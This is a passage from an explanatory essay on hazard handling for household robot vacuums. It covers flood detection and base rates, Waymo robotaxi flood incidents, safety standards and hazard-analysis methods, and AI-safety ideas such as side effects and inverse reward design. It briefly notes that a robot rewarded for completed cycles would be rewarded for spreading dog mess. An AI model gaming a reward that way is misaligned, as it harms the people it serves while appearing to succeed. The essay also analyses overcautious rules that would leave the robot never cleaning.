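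These figures are compatible because the images contained so little water. Together they imply that about 2 per cent of the pixels were water and that the program mislabelled about 3 per cent of the rest, enough for the false detections to outnumber the true ones. Some of the detections counted as false were wet ground, which Nguyen and colleagues had not marked as puddles but consider useful to detect. They suggest estimating depth, which their system could not do, so that insignificant water can be ignored. In a second test, where trees blocked the sky, only 22 per cent of the pixels labelled as water were correct. Since the method relies partly on light from the sky, it might do no better in a bathroom.

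Training a program on examples spares designers from writing thresholds, but the program's accuracy still depends on where the examples came from. For *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) drove a car fitted with cameras and a laser scanner as close as they safely could to water at five places around Brisbane, mostly after a major flood. They trained a neural network on images from one place, then scored it on how well the area it marked as water overlapped with the real area, with 100 per cent being a perfect match. The network scored 87 per cent at the place where it had trained and between 7 and 31 per cent at the other four. The 87 per cent probably overstates its accuracy, since it had trained on that same recording. Four existing models from other teams scored no higher than 43 per cent at any of the places.

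All of these programs had trouble detecting water further away, and they raised false alarms over shadows and uneven road surfaces. Distance matters much less for a vacuum cleaner, which is slow and can stop almost at once. The drop in performance between locations matters more, because a flood detector trained in a manufacturer's own test bathrooms is likely to do worse in customers' homes.

### The chance of a flood after an alarm

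Suppose the designers end up with a detector that raises an alarm in 95 per cent of flooded rooms and, mistakenly, in 5 per cent of dry ones. Both figures are invented. If 1 room visit in 1,000 meets a flood, as before, 100,000 visits produce these results on average:

| | Flooded | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

After an alarm, the chance that the room is flooded is 95/5,090, or about 1.9 per cent. This is low, even though the detector catches 95 per cent of floods, because few rooms are flooded. The share of visits in which the room is flooded is called the *base rate*. Dry rooms are so much more common that false alarms in 5 per cent of them far outnumber correct alarms in 95 per cent of flooded rooms.

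The robot should still stay out after an alarm, because the 1.9 per cent chance of a flood is above the entry threshold of about 1.1 per cent for a loss of 1,000 points. If it went in, it would lose about 7 points on average. Without an alarm, the chance of a flood is 5/94,910, or about 0.0053 per cent, so the robot should go in.

At five rooms a day, a robot that enters every room has about a 19 per cent chance of lasting a year. If it stays out of rooms that the detector flags, the chance rises to about 92 per cent. But the detector also raises about 93 alarms a year, of which fewer than two are real. An owner who keeps finding the bathroom dry and uncleaned may well disable the detector, as the household with the textured carpet did.

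The conclusion that the robot should obey the alarm depends on the figures. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Case | Chance of flood after alarm | Chance of flood with no alarm | Entry threshold | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.9% | 0.0053% | 1.1% | Stay out after an alarm |
| False alarms in 10% of dry rooms | 0.94% | 0.0056% | 1.1% | Enter every room |
| Floods in 1 visit in 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.0005% | 1.1% | Enter every room |
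| Loss of 1,000,000 points | 1.9% | 0.0053% | 0.0011% | Enter no room |

In the second and third cases, a robot that maximises its expected score drives into every flood its detector finds. The third case is worrying because it is probably closer to a real house.

A cautious designer who chose the last case would get a robot that never cleans. Even when the detector is silent, the chance of a flood is 0.0053 per cent, nearly five times the new threshold. Reducing false alarms would hardly help. The designers would have to cut the share of floods that the detector misses from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent before the robot left its dock. A strict logical rule would also stop the robot from cleaning. Thielscher's office robot entered a room only if it knew that nobody was inside, and a vacuum cleaner with a fallible detector can never know in that sense that a room is dry.

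In the third case, a second alarm from the same detector raises the chance of a flood from 0.19 per cent to about 3.5 per cent, well above the threshold, if the detector's errors are independent. But the errors of a single camera are unlikely to be independent. If polished tiles caused the first alarm, they will probably cause the second. A moisture sensor would be a better second check because shiny tiles do not set it off, although the robot would have to get close to the water to use it. The later JPL vehicle similarly slows down at a suspicious gap and then looks for reflections, which are a different kind of evidence.

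### Waymo's cars on flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026), but nobody was hurt.

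So the car detected the water, at least as a possible danger, and drove on anyway. This matches the defect described in the filing, which is that on faster roads the car may slow down but not stop when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The form's section for the cause is blank. Perhaps the software estimated that the water was shallow, or perhaps it treated slowing down as a sufficient response, but nothing in the filing favours either explanation.

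The hazard for a car also differs from the vacuum cleaner's. NHTSA describes it as loss of vehicle control, which can lead to a crash or injury, and does not mention damage to electronics. "Flooded" is also harder to define for a car, because cars can cross shallow water safely and the software has to decide whether a particular stretch is passable. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026) describes current vehicle perception as largely blind to standing water and unable to estimate its depth. The San Antonio car did detect standing water, though it may not have been able to estimate its depth. Human drivers can also misjudge floods, because water that looks shallow may hide washed-out pavement or a fast current, according to AccuWeather.

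Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the incident, and four days later its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo owns them all and had applied an interim remedy to every one by the end of 20 April. The remedy used weather-related limits and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It works much like a ban on wet rooms, except that it applies before the car has detected any water.

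The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May. Its letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) mentioned only the increased weather limits and Waymo's statement that it was working on additional software safeguards.

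The interim limits did not keep the cars out of floods. AccuWeather reports that on 20 May a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove the journalist Rachael Knudsen through flooded streets several times before leaving her stranded. Video from the same storms showed another car stalled in water that nearly reached its headlights. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. The limits were meant for faster roads, and it is unclear whether these streets counted as such, so the limits may have worked as designed but been too narrow.

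Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads*. At that rate, an event that occurs on one trip in a million happens about every two weeks.

On 18 November 2026, central San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados en las calles* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five Waymo cars stopped on flooded streets. One passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction, and the company's operators took half an hour to steer it remotely into the right-hand lane. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one car blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled on a flooded road. Waymo had already reduced its fleet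 that morning. It suspended the service at around 11 o'clock and resumed it the next day.

Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) calls the cars "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. An unwilling car has recognised the hazard, while an unable one may have recognised it too late. Either way, stopping is a much worse fallback for a car than for a vacuum cleaner, which can wait at the bathroom door without inconveniencing anyone. A car stopped in a flooded junction blocks the traffic and leaves its passenger surrounded by water.

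Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at four in the morning and did not say when it would resume. The invented figures for the vacuum cleaner show why such a pause can be sensible even if the sensors work as well as ever. Suppose a cold snap with a risk of burst pipes raises the chance of a flood from 1 visit in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Half of all alarms would then be real, and a room with no alarm would have a 0.28 per cent chance of being flooded, about fifty times the usual figure. With a loss of 1,000 points, the robot should still enter rooms that raise no alarm. With a loss of 5,000 points, the threshold is 0.22 per cent, so the robot should stay in its dock until the weather improves, although it could clean as usual on an ordinary day. Its own sensors cannot detect the change in the base rate, so it would need outside information, perhaps from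 a weather forecast or from a water meter that shows water running while nobody is at home.

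## Hazards that designers can list in advance

A robot has a flood detector only if somebody thought of floods before it left the factory. Even then, hand-coding does not suit every hazard equally well. It works best under four conditions:

- The designers know of the hazard.
- They can describe it in terms the robot can sense.
- It means the same in nearly every home.
- It has few exceptions.

Designers can write rules only for dangers they have thought of, and knowing about a danger in general may not be enough. Designers know that pipes burst, but they may never have pictured the robot at the bathroom door when one does.

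Designers have to define each hazard by something the robot's sensors can detect. A cliff, for example, is defined as too little reflected infrared light. If the robot cannot check a rule's condition, it will apply the rule at the wrong times or not at all.

A manufacturer writes one program for all its customers without seeing their homes, so a hazard it lists should be dangerous in every home. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, contrasts roads, where traffic laws and predictable layouts let engineers plan for safety, with kitchens, which have nothing equivalent. His example is a kettle of boiling water, which a robot tilts in the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

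The designers have to write and test another clause for each exception. If they forget one, the robot either skips safe work or does something dangerous.

### Five hazards compared

Stairs meet all four conditions, which helps explain why robot vacuums already have cliff sensors. A fall damages the robot in any home. The main exceptions are falls from low ledges, which designers allow for when they aim the sensor.

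A flooded room fits the category of hazards that designers can list in advance fairly well. Water affects a given model of robot the same way in every home, with few exceptions other than very small amounts. The least reliable part is the robot's water detector.

Live and dead cables look the same on camera, so designers can have the robot avoid all cables. This loses little, since a dead cable can also jam the brushes. They have to make an exception for the dock's power cable, or the robot might not return to the dock to charge.

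A lit candle on the floor is bright, hot and dangerous in any home, and designers can easily write a rule against approaching flames at floor level. But the rule would miss most candles, which stand on tables, out of view of a camera 8 centimetres above the floor. The robot could start a fire with one of these only by bumping the table or pulling on the tablecloth, and this is much less likely with a heavy dining table than with a wobbly side table. The candle may also be inside a glass lantern or be electric.

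Fragile heirlooms are almost impossible for designers to list in advance. Designers know that some homes contain precious objects, but not which objects those are. A camera can detect a vase, but not that it belonged to somebody's great-grandmother, and an identical vase next door may have cost five pounds. The owner can supply this information by marking a no-go zone in an app. The zone is also hand-coded knowledge, but it only has to be right for one home.

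| Hazard | Designers know of it | Robot can sense it | Same in nearly every home | Few exceptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hand-code |
| Flooded room | Yes | Partly | Yes, for one model of robot | Yes | Hand-code, and work on the detector |
| Live cable | Yes | The cable but not the current | Yes | Yes | Hand-code for all cables |
| Lit candle | Yes | Only near the floor | No | No | Hand-code for flames at floor level only |
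| Fragile heirloom | Only in general | The object but not its value | No | No | Leave to the owner |

Designers could try to handle the heirloom vase as they did the cable, by widening the rule to something the robot can sense. "Touch nothing that stands on the floor" would protect the vase, but it would also keep the robot from cleaning around chair legs, where crumbs collect. Widening a rule makes it easier to apply but usually adds exceptions, so it is worthwhile for cables but not for vases.

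### How safety engineers produce the list

Engineers begin with a systematic search for hazards, called *hazard identification*, often when they have little more than an outline of what the machine should do. *Method preliminary hazard analysis* (2019), a guide from Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH), presents the results in a table with columns for the hazard, its causes and consequences, its probability and severity, and the measures against it.

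To list hazards, engineers often use sets of prompts called *guide words*. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes several methods that use them, including HAZOP, which came from the chemical industry. A HAZOP team lists everything that enters or leaves the machine and applies words such as "no", "less", "reverse" and "as well as" to each item. For the air that a vacuum cleaner draws in, "no" could mean a blocked inlet, "reverse" could mean that the robot blows dust into the room, and "as well as" could mean that something else, such as water, comes in with the air. The team can therefore discover that water might enter the robot even if nobody has thought of a burst pipe.

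Once engineers have a detailed design, they can carry out a *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), in which they identify how each part or task could fail and what would follow. The row below applies the columns of Dogramadzi and colleagues' table for a rescue robot to the vacuum cleaner.

| Column | Entry for water entering the robot |
|---|---|
| Task | Clean a room |
| Failure mode | Short circuit on the main circuit board |
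| Cause | The inlet draws in water, or water seeps through the casing |
| Type of fault | Hardware |
| Effect | The robot stops for good, and its battery may overheat |
| Potential recovery | None without a repair |
| Severity | Critical |

The rescue robot's table gives a dead camera the same rating, also because it needs a repair.

This row contains most of what the robot's action model needs. The task corresponds to an action, the cause to a condition and the effect to a prediction, so an engineer could turn the row into "if the room is flooded, entering it shorts the robot" almost mechanically. The probability is harder to obtain. Engineers can measure how often water ruins a circuit board by wetting a few dozen boards, but they can't measure how often bathrooms flood in the same way, because that depends on the plumbing in users' homes. For their rescue robot, Dogramadzi and colleagues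 also found failure rates much harder to get for software and human error than for hardware.

### Starting from what the room contains

In 2011, Dogramadzi and colleagues, most of them at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, analysed the hazards of a robot waiter. Over six sessions, they went through its tasks using guide words for a service that is missing, unwanted, early, late, or obviously or subtly wrong. The words worked well for errors inside the robot, such as a gripper that fails to close. But the team could not judge how bad an error was without knowing what the robot might run into, so the discussion kept moving to its surroundings. For example, a robot that crosses the room too fast may knock over a chair or hit a child.

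The guide words brought up few features of the room beyond those the robot waiter needed for its job. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that such a list can look complete and mislead a manufacturer into thinking the assessment is too. For example, an engineer who looks only for faults would miss the hazard of a flooded bathroom, because every part of the robot vacuum works as designed until the water gets in.

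They therefore separate *mission tasks*, which the robot needs for its job, from *non-mission tasks*, which it needs to survive and avoid causing accidents. For the vacuum cleaner, sucking up dust is a mission task and staying out of the flooded room is a non-mission task. They suspect that non-mission tasks may make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do. A driverless train has few of them because its designers also control the track.

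Their method, *environmental survey hazard analysis*, starts from the surroundings and sorts everything in them into three classes:

- Environmental features include kinds of area, floor surfaces and conditions such as light and moisture.
- Obstacles and simple objects have no purposes of their own. The analysts sort them by shape (point, line, surface or solid) and sort the solid ones by whether they are fixed, movable or moving.
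- Agents move purposefully and include people, animals and other robots.

For each item in the robot's surroundings, analysts write down how the robot normally interacts with it, how that interaction could go wrong, what the consequences would be and what to do about them. In a bathroom, they would consider the tiles, damp air, bath mat, bucket and cat before asking whether any part of the robot might fail.

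Every object fits somewhere in this scheme, but the analysts still have to think of the objects. Dogramadzi and colleagues concede that nobody can formally guarantee a complete list of hazards, because the robot's working life and surroundings have no fixed limits. A method can offer a complete set of categories, which people fill with examples from their knowledge and intuition.

In a workshop lasting under two hours, four newcomers to the method applied it to the robot waiter. The published sample of their worksheet lists water on the floor as a hazard because the robot might slip and fall over, but it does not mention that the water could also cause a short circuit.

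In the other trial, a master's student listed the contents of a care home for a robot that guides elderly residents. The long list includes four of the five hazards in the table above (staircases, water on the floor, appliance cables and ceramic vases) but not candles. Water is listed twice, as a moisture condition and as a surface obstacle, but the duplication does no harm. The student brainstormed the list without surveying a real care home. Dogramadzi and colleagues say that a commercial product would need such a survey, and they recommend a team that includes experts. Caleb-Solly and Harper reported further progress on the method in *Towards an ontological framework for environmental survey hazard analysis of autonomous systems*, when it was still under development.

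Manufacturers also have a legal reason to list hazards thoroughly. Dogramadzi and colleagues explain that a manufacturer in the UK has to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and that one possible defence is that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A maker of robot vacuums could hardly claim this about water, because its own manual warns against wet floors.

### What the standards require

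ISO 12100 is the general international standard for machine safety. The published edition dates from 2010, and its replacement has been through several drafts. Voting on the third draft closed on 15 September 2026, according to Certifico, an Italian site on product regulation. Under the first draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), designers set the limits of the machine's use, space and lifetime, identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, and reduce them. In the clause on identifying hazards, the draft also adds a reference to the evolving behaviour of artificial intelligence.

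The standard leaves out damage to property, domestic animals and the environment, as DIN, the German standards body, notes in its summary. This is narrower than ISO/IEC's definition of harm, which includes property. Under ISO 12100, a designer has to consider whether a wet battery could injure the owner, but not whether the owner loses the robot. (Nor does the cat count.)

ISO 13482, which covers service robots for personal and commercial use, is more specific. The published edition dates from 2014, and ISO's *Robotics*, a catalogue page, lists a final draft of the new edition as awaiting approval. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), has clauses on environmental conditions, autonomous decisions and sensing the surface the robot travels on, and an annex of significant hazards about seven pages long. According to the introduction, not every hazard applies to every robot. If a robot does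 not meet the listed requirements, its makers must carry out a risk assessment to find out what protection it needs.

Vacuum cleaners also have electrical safety standards in the IEC 60335 series. Part 1 applies to household appliances in general, and Part 2-2 (seventh edition, 2019) adds requirements for vacuum cleaners and appliances that suck up water. These standards mainly protect people from dangers such as electric shock and fire. Their moisture tests depend on how much protection against water the maker claims, so a robot can meet the standards and still not work after a flood.

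### Sealing the robot first

ISO 12100 and ISO 13482 follow the same order of remedies as the ISO/IEC guide, from safe design down to information for users. The care home study sorted its remedies for stairs in the same way. It counted soft materials and a baby gate as safe design, a sensor pointed at the floor as a protective device, and telling users that the robot cannot climb stairs as information.

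For the flooded bathroom, this order puts sealing the robot before teaching it to avoid water. A vacuum cleaner has to draw in air, so its makers cannot seal it completely, but they could coat the circuit board and enclose the battery. Suppose this cuts the chance that a flood breaks the robot from 9 in 10 to 9 in 100. The table combines that invented figure with the 95 per cent detection rate of the flood detector from the previous section. It assumes five rooms a day and a robot that obeys every alarm.

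| Protection | Chance of breaking per room visit | Chance of lasting a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 in 10,000 | 19% |
| Partial seal | 9 in 100,000 | 85% |
| Detector | 4.5 in 100,000 | 92% |
| Both | 4.5 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

The detector saves more robots than the seal, which seems to count against the preferred order, but its false alarms leave dry rooms uncleaned. The seal causes no false alarms, and it also works when the water arrives after the robot has entered the room.

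Sealing the robot also changes the knowledge it needs. With a reward of 10 points and a loss of 1,000, the seal raises the highest chance of a flood at which the robot should enter from 1.1 per cent to about 11 per cent. After an alarm, the chance of a flood is only 1.9 per cent, so the sealed robot should go in and clean. Designers who wrote the avoidance rule before sealing the robot would have to revise it. They might still want the robot to stay out of real floods, since even a waterproof machine can carry dirty water onto the hall carpet.

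### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, published in 2022 for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has failed. It divides driving scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. The same grid works for a vacuum cleaner:

| | Known to the designers | Unknown to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | The flooded room after they think of it | The flooded room before they think of it |
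| Not hazardous | The flooded room once the robot can cope with it | A harmless situation that nobody considered |

When a designer first thinks of floods, the flooded room moves from unknown to known, but the robot is no safer until the designers add a seal, a detector or a rule that works. The flood that a Waymo car encountered in San Antonio was presumably already in the known and hazardous part of the grid, since the car detected the water and drove on.

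Developers can look for unknown hazards by analysis or by testing, but testing is slow when the hazard is rare. If floods affect 1 room visit in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 visits still has a 5 per cent chance of encountering none. One robot visiting five rooms a day would need more than a year and a half to complete that trial. A team could identify water as a hazard in an afternoon by listing what might be on a bathroom floor.

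### Hard-coding as researchers described it in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the paper with the wet mop and the electrical outlet, notes that reinforcement learning projects can often avoid disasters by hard-coding the safe behavior. For example, a robot helicopter can be programmed to override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They expected it to become harder as agents became more autonomous and worked in more complex surroundings.

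Their test applies to a whole application, whereas the four conditions apply to one hazard at a time. By their standard, a household robot is a poor candidate for hard-coding, because too many things can go wrong in a home and nobody knows all of them. Designers therefore have good reason not to rely on hard-coding alone, but the rule about stairs is still worth including because it protects the robot from stairs even if they have missed many other hazards.

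The helicopter that Amodei and colleagues discuss can measure its height with an altimeter, and hitting the ground is bad wherever it flies, so they did not need to discuss sensing or differences between places. Elsewhere in the paper, they give an example closer to the heirloom, a vase that a robot might knock over. A designer can penalise the robot for this, they write, but it "may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption". The heirloom adds a difficulty that a longer list would not solve, because breaking the same vase may deserve a large penalty in one home and hardly any in another.

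Ten years later, Barez still asks for a few hard limits, although the robots he has in mind interpret spoken requests and invent their own plans. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake, both of which should work even when the AI is wrong. The zones meet most of the four conditions, since designers know that people are fragile in every home and sensors can usually detect them. They fall short on exceptions, because a robot that helps somebody out of a chair has to touch that person.

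## Hazards that no list covers

A team can put stairs, floods and cables on its list of hazards and still miss something that breaks the robot. One can argue that every hand-written list will miss something, because an action can go wrong in an unlimited number of circumstances and a designer can write down only finitely many of them.

The argument has a gap, because one rule on a list can cover any number of circumstances. "Never leave the dock", for example, protects the robot from everything it might meet on its rounds. The argument works only if every list broad enough to cover all the dangers also forbids much of the cleaning that the owner bought the robot to do.

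### The boat and the bathroom

McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, illustrates the endless conditions with a rowing boat. People can cross a river in it only if the oars and rowlocks are there, are unbroken and fit each other. Somebody can go on adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another. McCarthy calls this the *qualification problem*. (The frame problem, by contrast, concerns what an action leaves unchanged.)

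McCarthy also imagines posing the old puzzle about three missionaries and three cannibals crossing a river in a two-seat boat. The listener suggests walking to a bridge upstream, since nobody said there wasn't one. When the questioner rules out bridges, the listener proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he hears the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy calls the listener a dunce, but admits that the puzzle's wording doesn't rule out the bridge.

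Suppose a designer starts to define "the bathroom is safe to enter" with the condition "there is no standing water". A tester could then ask about spilt shampoo that the wheels could slip on, broken glass, a hairdryer cord, a wet flannel that could jam the brush, a gap where a plumber has lifted a floorboard, a door that a draught could slam behind the robot, and a pipe that will burst in five minutes. Most of these hazards need conditions of their own, and the slammed door matters only if nobody is at home to open it.

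Most of these hazards hardly ever occur, and a designer could reasonably ignore any one of them, but small chances add up. A hundred hazards that each break the robot on 1 room visit in a million will together break it on about 1 visit in 10,000. At five rooms a day, about 17 per cent of robots would break this way within a year.

### Describing water in logic

Even water, which is already on the list, is hard to describe fully. In the late 1970s Patrick Hayes proposed writing out people's everyday knowledge of the physical world in logic, and he worked out the part about liquids in his paper "Ontology for Liquids". Davis (2010), in *Pouring Liquids*, says that Hayes's paper became famous at once but that hardly anyone has built on it since.

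Hayes sorted liquids along four dimensions. A liquid can be in bulk or divided into drops. It can be still, moving lazily or moving energetically. It can be supported or unsupported, and it can fill a space or lie close to a surface. That gives 24 combinations, of which Hayes thought 15 were physically possible. The water from a burst pipe might pass through four of them on its way out of the bathroom:

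| Water | Bulk or divided | Movement | Supported | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray from the pipe | Divided | Energetic | No | In a space |
| Pool behind the door sill | Bulk | Still | Yes | In a space |
| Trickle under the door | Bulk | Lazy | Yes | Close to a surface |
| Damp patch on the hall carpet | Divided | Still | Yes | Close to a surface |

A designer who gave the robot the rule "water is dangerous" would have to specify which kinds of water, because a pool would ruin the robot and a damp patch probably would not.

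It is also unclear what counts as the same water. Collins (1990) describes two answers that Hayes gave. A program can treat a liquid as whatever a certain place contains, or as a particular piece of stuff that travels. If "the water in the bathroom" means whatever the bathroom contains, any water that crosses the sill no longer counts. A program that follows the piece of stuff can track the leak into the hall, but it has to handle a piece that splits, spreads and soaks into things.

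Hayes's theory has difficulty with this kind of movement because it represents an event as a region of space that lasts for some time, and assumes that nearly all such regions keep the same shape. This works for a pool, but not for a spreading leak, which changes shape all the time. Davis points out that the assumption also fails for both of Hayes's own examples, an overflowing bath and a liquid running out of a tilted container, so nobody can fill in the details of the proofs. In Hayes's theory, water that passes the rim of the bath has to fall straight down, so it can never get clear of the rim. Hayes later wrote that axiomatising the geometry involved "does get rather complicated".

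Davis's own theory, published some thirty years after Hayes's first draft, can be used to prove that liquid poured from a pitcher will land in a pail without knowing the exact shape of either. But it leaves out splashes, wet surfaces, absorption and surface tension, and it makes wrong predictions about liquid flowing down a channel. Davis considers the channel problem probably the most important gap. Several of these gaps apply to the flooded flat, where water runs along the grout between the tiles, wets the floor and soaks into the carpet.

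A designer can still write the rule "if the floor is wet, stay out" without a theory of liquids. The robot needs such a theory if it is supposed to predict whether a leak in the bathroom will reach the hall before the robot gets back to its dock. Engineers can simulate flowing water very accurately, but as Davis notes, they need precise shapes to do it, and the robot has no exact measurements of the floor's slope or the height of the gap under the door.

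The most determined attempt to write down common sense is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. For decades his staff typed in facts and rules that people normally take for granted, eventually millions of them. Businesses and government agencies have used Cyc for specialised work. Lenat had hoped that the program would eventually know enough to learn most of the rest by reading, but it never did so on anything like that scale. Much of Cyc is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge how much of common sense it covers. Its history does not prove that such a list is impossible to complete, but it gives a vacuum cleaner company little reason to expect to finish one within a year.

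### Four ways to miss a hazard

Much of the damage that designers fail to foresee consists of *negative side effects*, which Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar define in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones. They give three reasons why an agent may have no information about these effects beforehand: the effects are inherently hard to identify, people may use the machine somewhere different from where its makers tested it, and many of the effects depend on what a particular user minds.

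Designers can miss an object altogether. On 3 January 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, was asleep on her floor when a robot vacuum sucked in her hair. According to TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015), the pain woke her, and she could not free herself and called the fire department. Two paramedics freed her, and she lost several strands of hair but escaped serious injury. Robot vacuums are supposed to pick up loose hair, and the designers had presumably not considered that someone's head might be on the floor.

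Saisubramanian and colleagues and a public collection of such cases at Oregon State University both identify the machine as a Roomba, but this appears to be wrong. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, originally did too, but added an update in which iRobot, which makes the Roomba, said the vacuum was not one of its models.

Sometimes the designers know about every object involved but miss the danger of combining them. In Florida in 2016, a robot vacuum drove over dog mess and kept cleaning, smearing it around the house. According to Oregon State University's entry, the robot completed its cycle, so a robot rewarded for completed cycles would have been rewarded for this one. Television and voice ordering were also both familiar, but in another entry, an Amazon voice assistant ordered dollhouses for its owners because somebody on television had asked for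 one.

Other harms depend on who lives in the home. The collection includes a Roomba that chipped paint off the bottoms of doors. A tenant might lose part of a deposit over this, while a family about to redecorate might not care. For this reason, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, make the penalty for a side effect depend on the user's tolerance, and they consider the penalty hard to specify at the design stage. The hair incident also depended partly on the household. Sitting and sleeping on the floor are common in South Korea, according to TimesLIVE, so a test in homes where everyone sleeps in a bed would probably never have revealed the problem.

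A list can also become incomplete after the robot has left the factory, since software updates can have unintended effects. When Facebook updated its automatic moderation software in November 2020, the software blocked legitimate advertisements from many small businesses. Similarly, a vacuum maker might send out an update that lets its robots climb higher door sills. A robot could then enter a bathroom it couldn't reach before, although nothing in the house has changed. The house can also change, for example when the owner buys a puppy.

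Most of these robots finished their work, which is typical. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that designers struggle to identify side effects that leave a task unaffected, but find those that stop it relatively easily. A flood stops the robot, so designers are more likely to notice this hazard in testing, if the test includes a flood.

Manufacturers can add a hazard to the list once it has turned up. In Boston, self-driving cars that would not run into obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that refused to move. Their engineers later programmed them to edge forward and startle the birds. Such a correction can still help a car that was only delayed, but after a vacuum cleaner has short-circuited, it can help only other robots.

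### What the replies cost

Researchers have proposed several ways to protect an agent from dangers that nobody listed. Each has a drawback, which the table estimates for a robot that makes 1,825 room visits a year. All the assumptions behind these estimates are invented.

| Reply | Assumption | Cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a room as safe unless a listed hazard is present | Unlisted hazards break the robot on 1 visit in 10,000 | No lost cleaning, but a 17% chance of a broken robot |
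| Avoid any liquid | Harmless drops on the floor on 1 visit in 10 | About 180 rooms left dirty |
| Avoid any unfamiliar floor | A new rug in one of the five rooms | 365 rooms left dirty |
| Ask a person about anything unfamiliar | Something unfamiliar on 1 visit in 50 | About 37 interruptions |

McCarthy proposed the default in the top row. His method, *circumscription*, lets a program conjecture that the only things that can prevent an action are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. A boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, so if the facts imply no leak and no missing oars, the program concludes that the boat can cross. If it later receives the fact that the boat leaks, it withdraws the conclusion. The program can therefore ignore the sea monster, and the robot can work without first proving that no draught will slam the door.

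McCarthy says that the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. The program treats any hazard that nobody entered as absent. This does no harm in a puzzle, which by convention contains nothing that it doesn't mention. For a real river, McCarthy would treat the conclusion as a hypothesis, and a cautious program might look for further facts before acting on it, though this helps only if the robot has some idea what to look for.

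McCarthy objects to replacing the default with probabilities because people normally settle on the ordinary interpretation before they have thought of sea monsters, so they have no probability for one. The entry thresholds calculated earlier similarly treat an unlisted hazard as having a probability of zero. A designer could add a catch-all entry, "something else goes wrong", at 1 in 10,000. With a loss of 1,000 points, this lowers the value of every room by a tenth of a point. It is an honest estimate, but because it is the same for every room, it gives the robot no reason to avoid any particular one.

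Broad categories do distinguish between rooms. A rule against any liquid covers milk, paint and cooking oil without naming them, though it would not have helped the woman in Changwon, whose accident did not involve liquid. It would also keep the robot out whenever somebody had just showered. If the robot finds harmless drops on a tenth of its visits, it gives up the 10 points for a clean room each time, an average loss of 1 point per visit. Floods on 1 visit in 1,000 would otherwise lose it an average of 0.9 points per visit, so the rule loses slightly more than it saves unless other dangerous liquids are fairly common.

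### Treating the unfamiliar as possibly dangerous

A more ambitious idea is to have the robot work out which situations its designers did not consider. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward for a robot that will travel over terrain made of dirt and grass. She wants it to reach its target quickly and keep off the grass. She does not think of lava, so her reward gives it no sensible value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

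They suggest that the robot should treat the reward as evidence of what the engineer wanted, and interpret it in the light of the places she had in mind when she wrote it. They assume that if she really wants reward *r*, the probability that she writes down reward *r*′ is proportional to

exp(β × V),

where V is how much of *r* a robot that pursues *r*′ can expect to earn in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this round and gives the probability of each *r*, given the *r*′ that she wrote. If the training environment contained no lava, the value of lava made no difference to V. A reward that punishes lava heavily is then exactly as likely as it was before she wrote anything.

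The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can reach a dirty patch worth 10 points by a short route over three ordinary tiles and one flooded tile, or by a detour over eight ordinary tiles. It loses 1 point for each ordinary tile it crosses. The designers' reward assigns no value to the flooded tile, and the robot assigns equal probability to true values of 10, 0 and −10.

| Value of the flooded tile | Short route | Detour |
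|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 2 |
| 0, as written | 7 | 2 |
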